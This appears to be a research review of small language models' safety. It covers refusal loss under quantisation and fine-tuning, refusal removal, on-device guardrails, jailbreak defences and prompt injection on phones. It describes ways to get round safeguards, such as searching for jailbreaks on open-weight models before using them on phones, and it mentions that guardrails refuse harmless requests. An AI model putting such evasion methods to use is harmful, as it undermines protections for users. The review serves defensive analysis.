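In the controlled experiments by Bowen, Ji and their colleagues, by contrast, the larger models became unsafe faster, at least at first. Those experiments used harmful examples, whereas medical training uses mostly harmless ones. A large model might be better at learning medicine without losing its refusals, and also quicker to learn harmful behaviour from harmful examples. Testing this would require giving models of several sizes from one family the same harmless and harmful training.

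Quantisation can sometimes reverse the safety damage from fine-tuning. *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper* (2024) kept the original model intact and compressed only the changes from fine-tuning. This helped models of 7 and 13 billion parameters keep their original refusals, though they lost some performance. *Q-realign* (2026) repairs refusals during 8-bit quantisation. Its average harmfulness score was 7.64%, the lowest among the defences the paper compared.

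### How the network stores refusals

A model's refusals appear to depend on a small part of its internal activity. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a refusal direction, like the one König and colleagues used to weaken their teacher models, largely determines whether a model refuses. They found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models, ranging from small models to one with 72 billion parameters, so small models do not seem to store refusals in a fundamentally different way from large ones.

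Quantisation hardly changes this direction, even in models that lose many refusals. Kadadekar measured the cosine similarity between the direction before and after quantisation, which is 1 when two directions are identical, and found that it stayed above 0.97 in every case. The network evidently still has the direction, but may activate it too weakly or on the wrong prompts.

Kaya measured how strongly each prompt activated the refusal direction. Ordinary 4-bit rounding weakened this activation in Qwen2.5-3B and slightly strengthened it in Llama-3.2-3B, which matches the changes in their behaviour. But in some other altered versions of Qwen, the activation weakened nearly as much and the model did not comply more often. Across 15 versions of Qwen, the correlation between the change in activation and the change in compliance was −0.44 and not statistically significant. The refusal direction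 is therefore only a partial guide to how a quantised model will behave.

Kadadekar also found that the neurons that reacted most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the rest. That might explain why quantisation can disturb refusals at all, but the ratio was no higher in the versions that became dangerous. Pruning could harm refusals in a similar way if they depend on small weights, as Li and colleagues suggest, but their experiment did not identify the weights involved.

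### Fewer refusals or less to expose

A small model can lose more refusals than a large one and still become less useful to an attacker. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, studied what remains after someone deliberately removes the refusals. Its 2025 article *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* covers five Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The measure is:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on hazardous chemistry questions × compliance with dangerous requests

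With their refusals removed, the models complied with most requests, and the larger ones knew more of the answers. The product of compliance and knowledge therefore grew with model size, as did the gap between the original and altered models.

The measure is rough. The chemistry questions are multiple choice with four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%, and picking the right option is easier than giving working instructions. The compliance score comes from StrongREJECT, so greater ability may raise it too, as in Bowen and colleagues' experiment.

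An invented example shows how both effects can occur together. The last two columns give the share of harmful requests that receive a useful answer.

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Useful when it complies | Useful harmful answers before | Useful harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% | 30% | 30% | 3% | 21% |
| Large | 95% | 60% | 90% | 4.5% | 36% |

The small model's refusal rate falls by 60 points and the large model's by only 35, but the large model ends up giving more useful harmful answers.

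The evidence that small models lose refusals more easily is strongest for accidental damage from 4-bit quantisation. In Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ tests, Llama-3.2-1B lost about three times as many points as the 3-billion-parameter version. Both models come from the same developer and release, so differences in developer or release can't explain the gap. The results from *MOMAT* show the same pattern, and so do the Qwen3 results if the incoherent replies are taken at face value. But most of these comparisons cover only two sizes, and a single 4-bit conversion can have a large enough effect to produce such a gap by itself. Repeating the conversion several times at each size, with different calibration text, would show how much of the gap comes from size.

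The robustness of a model's refusals matters less when people set out to remove them, because anyone with the weights can keep modifying the model until it stops refusing. What they gain depends mainly on the model's capabilities, so they usually gain less from a small model.

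## Small models on phones and laptops

A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen prompts and answers, notice accounts that repeatedly try to break the rules, and replace the model for every user on the same day. All of this is harder when the model runs on the user's own device, so safety depends more on the refusals trained into the weights.

Monitoring is the safeguard that suffers most when a model runs on a phone or laptop. Gemini Nano, Google's model for Android phones, runs inside a system service called AICore. According to Google's guide for app developers, *Gemini Nano*, AICore keeps no record of prompts or answers after processing them. This protects privacy, but it means Google cannot spot someone trying one jailbreak after another.

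AICore slows such attempts down. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* describes a quota on each app's requests and a rule that apps can use the model only while they are open on the screen. An attacker could avoid both by searching for jailbreaks on a similar open-weight model and trying only the best ones on the phone. Google built the newest version of Gemini Nano, Gemini Nano 4, on the two smallest Gemma 4 models, which anyone can download. Jailbreaks found on those models might not work on the phone, since even identically trained models can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks.

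Memory is the other constraint. Weights take up roughly this much space:

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per weight / 8

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* describes a model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple trained to work with 2-bit weights, so its weights take up about 0.75 GB. At 4 bits, a guard model with 1 billion parameters would add 0.5 GB, and one with 8 billion would add 4 GB, over five times the size of the model it protects. Both models share the phone's memory with the operating system and open apps, so developers have a strong reason to choose a small guard.

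The stakes are also lower than for a large cloud model. Harmful answers from small models are often low in quality, and many built-in models do only narrow jobs. Google first offered Gemini Nano to app developers for fixed tasks such as summarising text, and an attacker can do little with a proofreading button. In its talk *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), Apple advised developers against using its model for code, arithmetic or unchecked facts.

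These limits are loosening. InfoQ's *Android GenAI Prompt API Enables Natural Language Requests with Gemini Nano* (2025) reports that Google opened the model to free-form prompts, and apps can now also use it as an agent that calls software tools. The models are also improving. Human graders preferred Apple's 2026 on-device model to its predecessor on 45.6% of text prompts and preferred the predecessor on 23.3%.

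### What the companies ship

Apple's third generation of models includes two that run on the device. One has 3 billion parameters. The other has 20 billion, kept in the device's storage, but loads only 1 to 4 billion at a time. Its total is well above the usual limit for a small language model, although it does about as much computation per word as one.

The table shows where the main protections sit for these models and three others. Phi Silica is Microsoft's built-in model for Windows laptops.

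| Model | In the weights | In the operating system | Left to the app developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device models | Safety training in several languages; training to put the app's instructions above users' prompts | Guardrails on input and output | Safe instructions, handling of users' text, testing |
| Gemini Nano | Safety training; safety data in add-ons for particular apps | Filters on input and output | Safety of the app as a whole |
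| Phi Silica | Training of the Phi family | Filters on input and output; the most severe content always blocked | Strictness of the filters below that level |
| Gemma 4, downloaded | Safety training | None | Any filter at all |

Apple's guardrails check the app's instructions, the user's prompt and any calls to software tools, then check the model's answer. Apple tells developers never to put untrusted text in the instructions, because the model gives instructions priority. It also says that careful instructions are "not bulletproof" and suggests safer designs, such as letting users choose from ready-made prompts.

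The add-ons for Gemini Nano are small sets of extra weights that adapt the model to one app. The fine-tuning experiments showed that adapting a model can weaken its refusals. *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024) explains that Google mixes safety data suited to the app into this training. Microsoft lets outside developers load their own add-ons for Phi Silica, so the quality of any safety data depends on those developers.

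Phi Silica can take in only about 3,500 tokens at once. This may protect it a little against long jailbreaks, as a short limit seemed to do for Phi-3-mini. But Microsoft presents the limit as a drawback for long documents and conversations, so a later version may not have it.

None of these companies publishes enough to show how often its protections fail. Microsoft has released no evaluation figures for Phi Silica, and Apple reports "significant progress" on safety without giving failure rates. Google DeepMind tested Gemma 4 without filters and reports "minimal policy violations" at every size and major improvements over Gemma 3, but gives no numbers. Mitra's attacks support the claim of improvement for the 31-billion-parameter version, but he did not test the versions meant for phones.

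Independent tests of the built-in models are rare. *A First Look*, a test of Apple's 2025 model by the security company CyCraft, found that most attacks failed but a few produced answers that might help an attacker. An attack through Apple's software has to get past both the guardrails and the model's own training, so the result does not show how well the model would resist attacks without the guardrails.

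The guardrails also block harmless requests. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the person who wrote Apple's safety guide asks developers to send in examples of false refusals. Developers may turn off the guardrails in some cases, but the model itself can still refuse.

### Tests of defences for small models

Wang and colleagues tested four defences that act on the prompt on all 59 small models in their survey, and tested adversarial training on three. They measured success with a separate classifier. The table summarises their results.

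| Defence | Where it helped | Where it barely helped |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, which rejects prompts containing unnatural stretches of text | GCG, AutoDAN, SimpleAdaptive | PAIR and PAP, which use natural language |
| Llama Guard 3-1B, Meta's small guard model | Most attacks, with success roughly halved | SimpleAdaptive, cut by only 2% |
| Retokenisation, which splits the prompt's words into different pieces | Most attacks, with success cut to about 20% | Weak families such as StableLM |
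| Safety reminders added to the prompt | Families that already refused well | Weak families |
| Adversarial training | SimpleAdaptive, AutoDAN and most suffix attacks | Crescendo |

The small guard probably missed SimpleAdaptive because the attack wraps the harmful question in a long, deceptive template. The perplexity filter caught that template but let through PAIR's fluent rewordings, which the guard handled better. Using the guard and filter together might therefore stop more attacks than either alone, but Wang and colleagues tested them separately, so the size of any gain is unknown.

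Retokenisation worked partly by making the models misread prompts. MobiLlama-1B read "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and gave a harmless, irrelevant answer. Misreading could also spoil answers to ordinary requests. An attack success rate doesn't measure that, or how many harmless prompts a guard blocks.

Reminders reduced attack success to between 54% and 86% of its original level in the stronger families. They did little in the weaker families, and MobileLLaMA became slightly easier to attack. With a reminder, Qwen2.5-1.5B began one answer with "Sure", then identified the harm and changed course, while H2O-Danube2 mentioned safety but still gave the harmful content. Reminders seem to activate safety training a model already has, which would also explain why they did little for the worst models in the hospital robot survey.

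Adversarial training adds what the weak models lack and uses no extra memory on the device. After training, attacks succeeded 10% of the time on average across the twelve forms of request. But the protection is uneven, and an attacker can choose the form that works best. Crescendo still succeeded about 43% of the time and accounts for roughly a third of that average.

A developer could add many-turn attacks to the training. Nobody has shown that this would work as well, and a small model may struggle to track where a conversation is heading. EASE, the method that teaches a small model to reason only about suspicious prompts, also puts the defence in the weights, but the reasoning takes time and uses battery power whenever it runs.

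### A guard that also marks the results

Yi and colleagues report much better results with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter guard. They used it to screen prompts for four small models under two attacks. GCG's success rate fell from between 20% and 80% to zero on all four models, and DeepInception's fell from between 30% and 76% to 2% or less.

The same guard also judged whether the models' answers were harmful, so the test cannot detect harm that the guard fails to recognise. Suppose the guard fails to recognise 10% of harmful requests and the harmful answers to them. It lets those prompts through, the model complies, and the guard marks the answers as safe. The measured success rate is zero, but the true rate is 10%. The measured rate would also be zero, under any judge, if the guard had stopped every prompt, so the success rates alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

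Yi and colleagues also tried SmoothLLM, which makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each and combines the model's responses. It cut GCG's success rate to between 2% and 20%, and DeepInception's to 10% or less. This test used the guard only to judge responses, so it is somewhat better evidence that the attacks are easy to disrupt. But the model has to answer several versions of each prompt, which is a lot of computation for a phone.

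The two studies don't show how much less protection a small guard gives than a large one, because they used different attacks and judges. A fair comparison would run both guards on the same prompts and have people, or an unrelated classifier, label the answers.

They also tested the guards on prompts only, whereas Apple, Google and Microsoft check answers as well. An answer is often easier to judge than the prompt that produced it. SimpleAdaptive can hide a request inside a template, but if the model complies in plain language, the harmful content is visible in the answer. The shipped systems may therefore do better than a 2% reduction against such attacks.

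### Old models that stay in use

Google can update Gemini Nano through AICore, but the version a phone can run depends on its hardware. Google (2026) reported in April that the model was available on more than 140 million devices. In August, Android Authority's *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?* (2026) counted only seven phones that supported version 4. Google's list still includes phones on versions 2 and 3, and newer phones don't always run newer versions. The Pixel 9, from 2024, runs version 3, while the Xiaomi 17, from 2025, runs version 2.

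An older version is not necessarily less safe. Google doesn't publish failure rates for any version, and the Gemma models show that a new generation can be less safe than the last. The filters are in AICore rather than in the weights, so Google may also be able to improve them on phones that cannot run the newest model.

Google's most ambitious features also require newer hardware. According to 9to5Google, the Gemini Intelligence package needs at least version 3, 12 GB of memory and six years of security updates. Older phones therefore mostly lack the features that act most freely on a user's behalf, which limits what an attacker can make an old model do on them.

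Downloaded weights have no equivalent of AICore, so nobody can recall them or make their owners install a replacement. Google released Gemma 4 in 2026, but every copy of Gemma 3 still works, including those inside apps whose developers have stopped maintaining them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers have no technical way to enforce limits on how people use open weights, and that a model's safety does not automatically carry over to versions derived from it. It proposes a checklist that would have developers retest safety after distillation or preference training.

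Before release, developers could instead try to make refusals harder to remove. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reviewed the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open models of 2025. The documentation for six models mentioned filtering the training data, in some cases in only one to three sentences, and none mentioned training to resist tampering. Developers may do more than they document, but users have no way to know.

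### Evidence of misuse

Most public evidence of misuse concerns large or recent models. Wang and colleagues, for example, illustrate the danger of jailbreaks with the case of a man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel in January 2025 after getting information from ChatGPT, which runs in the cloud.

The evidence on hacking has the same limitation, because it concerns the more capable open models. The NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, expects most criminal groups to use or adapt commercial and open models in the period to 2027, and judges that capable open models probably make it easier to build such tools. Lawfare supports its concern about open weights with an evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model far too large for a phone, was competitive on structured security tasks with Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models of a few weeks earlier. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen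 as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reports a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute about open models that could soon match the leading ones.

These sources show that attackers value cheap access and the freedom to modify a model, but not that they prefer models with fragile refusals. Someone who holds the weights of a strong model can remove its refusals, so they have little reason to pick a weak one that complies more readily. A small model might still suit work that needs volume more than skill, such as writing abusive messages or simple scams.

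The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that small models are rarely misused. Cloud companies discover misuse by examining their own records, but a model running offline sends them no data. Investigators would have to find the model on a seized device or recognise its writing, which is hard to do from a short scam message.

### When the attacker is someone else

Prompt injection is a different problem, because the owner of the device is the victim. An attacker who wants to redirect someone's phone assistant has to defeat the model installed on that phone, which may be weak or old. Wang and colleagues warn that models on phones often connect closely to the operating system, so a successful attack could compromise the device.

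Content filters are poorly suited to stopping instructions hidden in emails. The filter categories Microsoft names for Phi Silica are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and a hidden instruction to forward the user's latest message to a stranger fits none of them. The model itself has to distinguish an instruction in an email from one given by the user.

Small models have a mixed record on ranking instructions by source. E2B and E4B, the two models behind Gemini Nano 4, gave the system prompt little or no extra weight in tests by Balp-Straffon and colleagues. Google adapts the models before putting them on phones and may have improved this behaviour, but has published no figures showing whether it did.

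An app developer can reduce the risk without a better model. For example, an assistant that only summarises email doesn't need permission to send it, and one that sends email can ask the user to confirm each message. These restrictions still work when the model is fooled, and they take up almost no memory.
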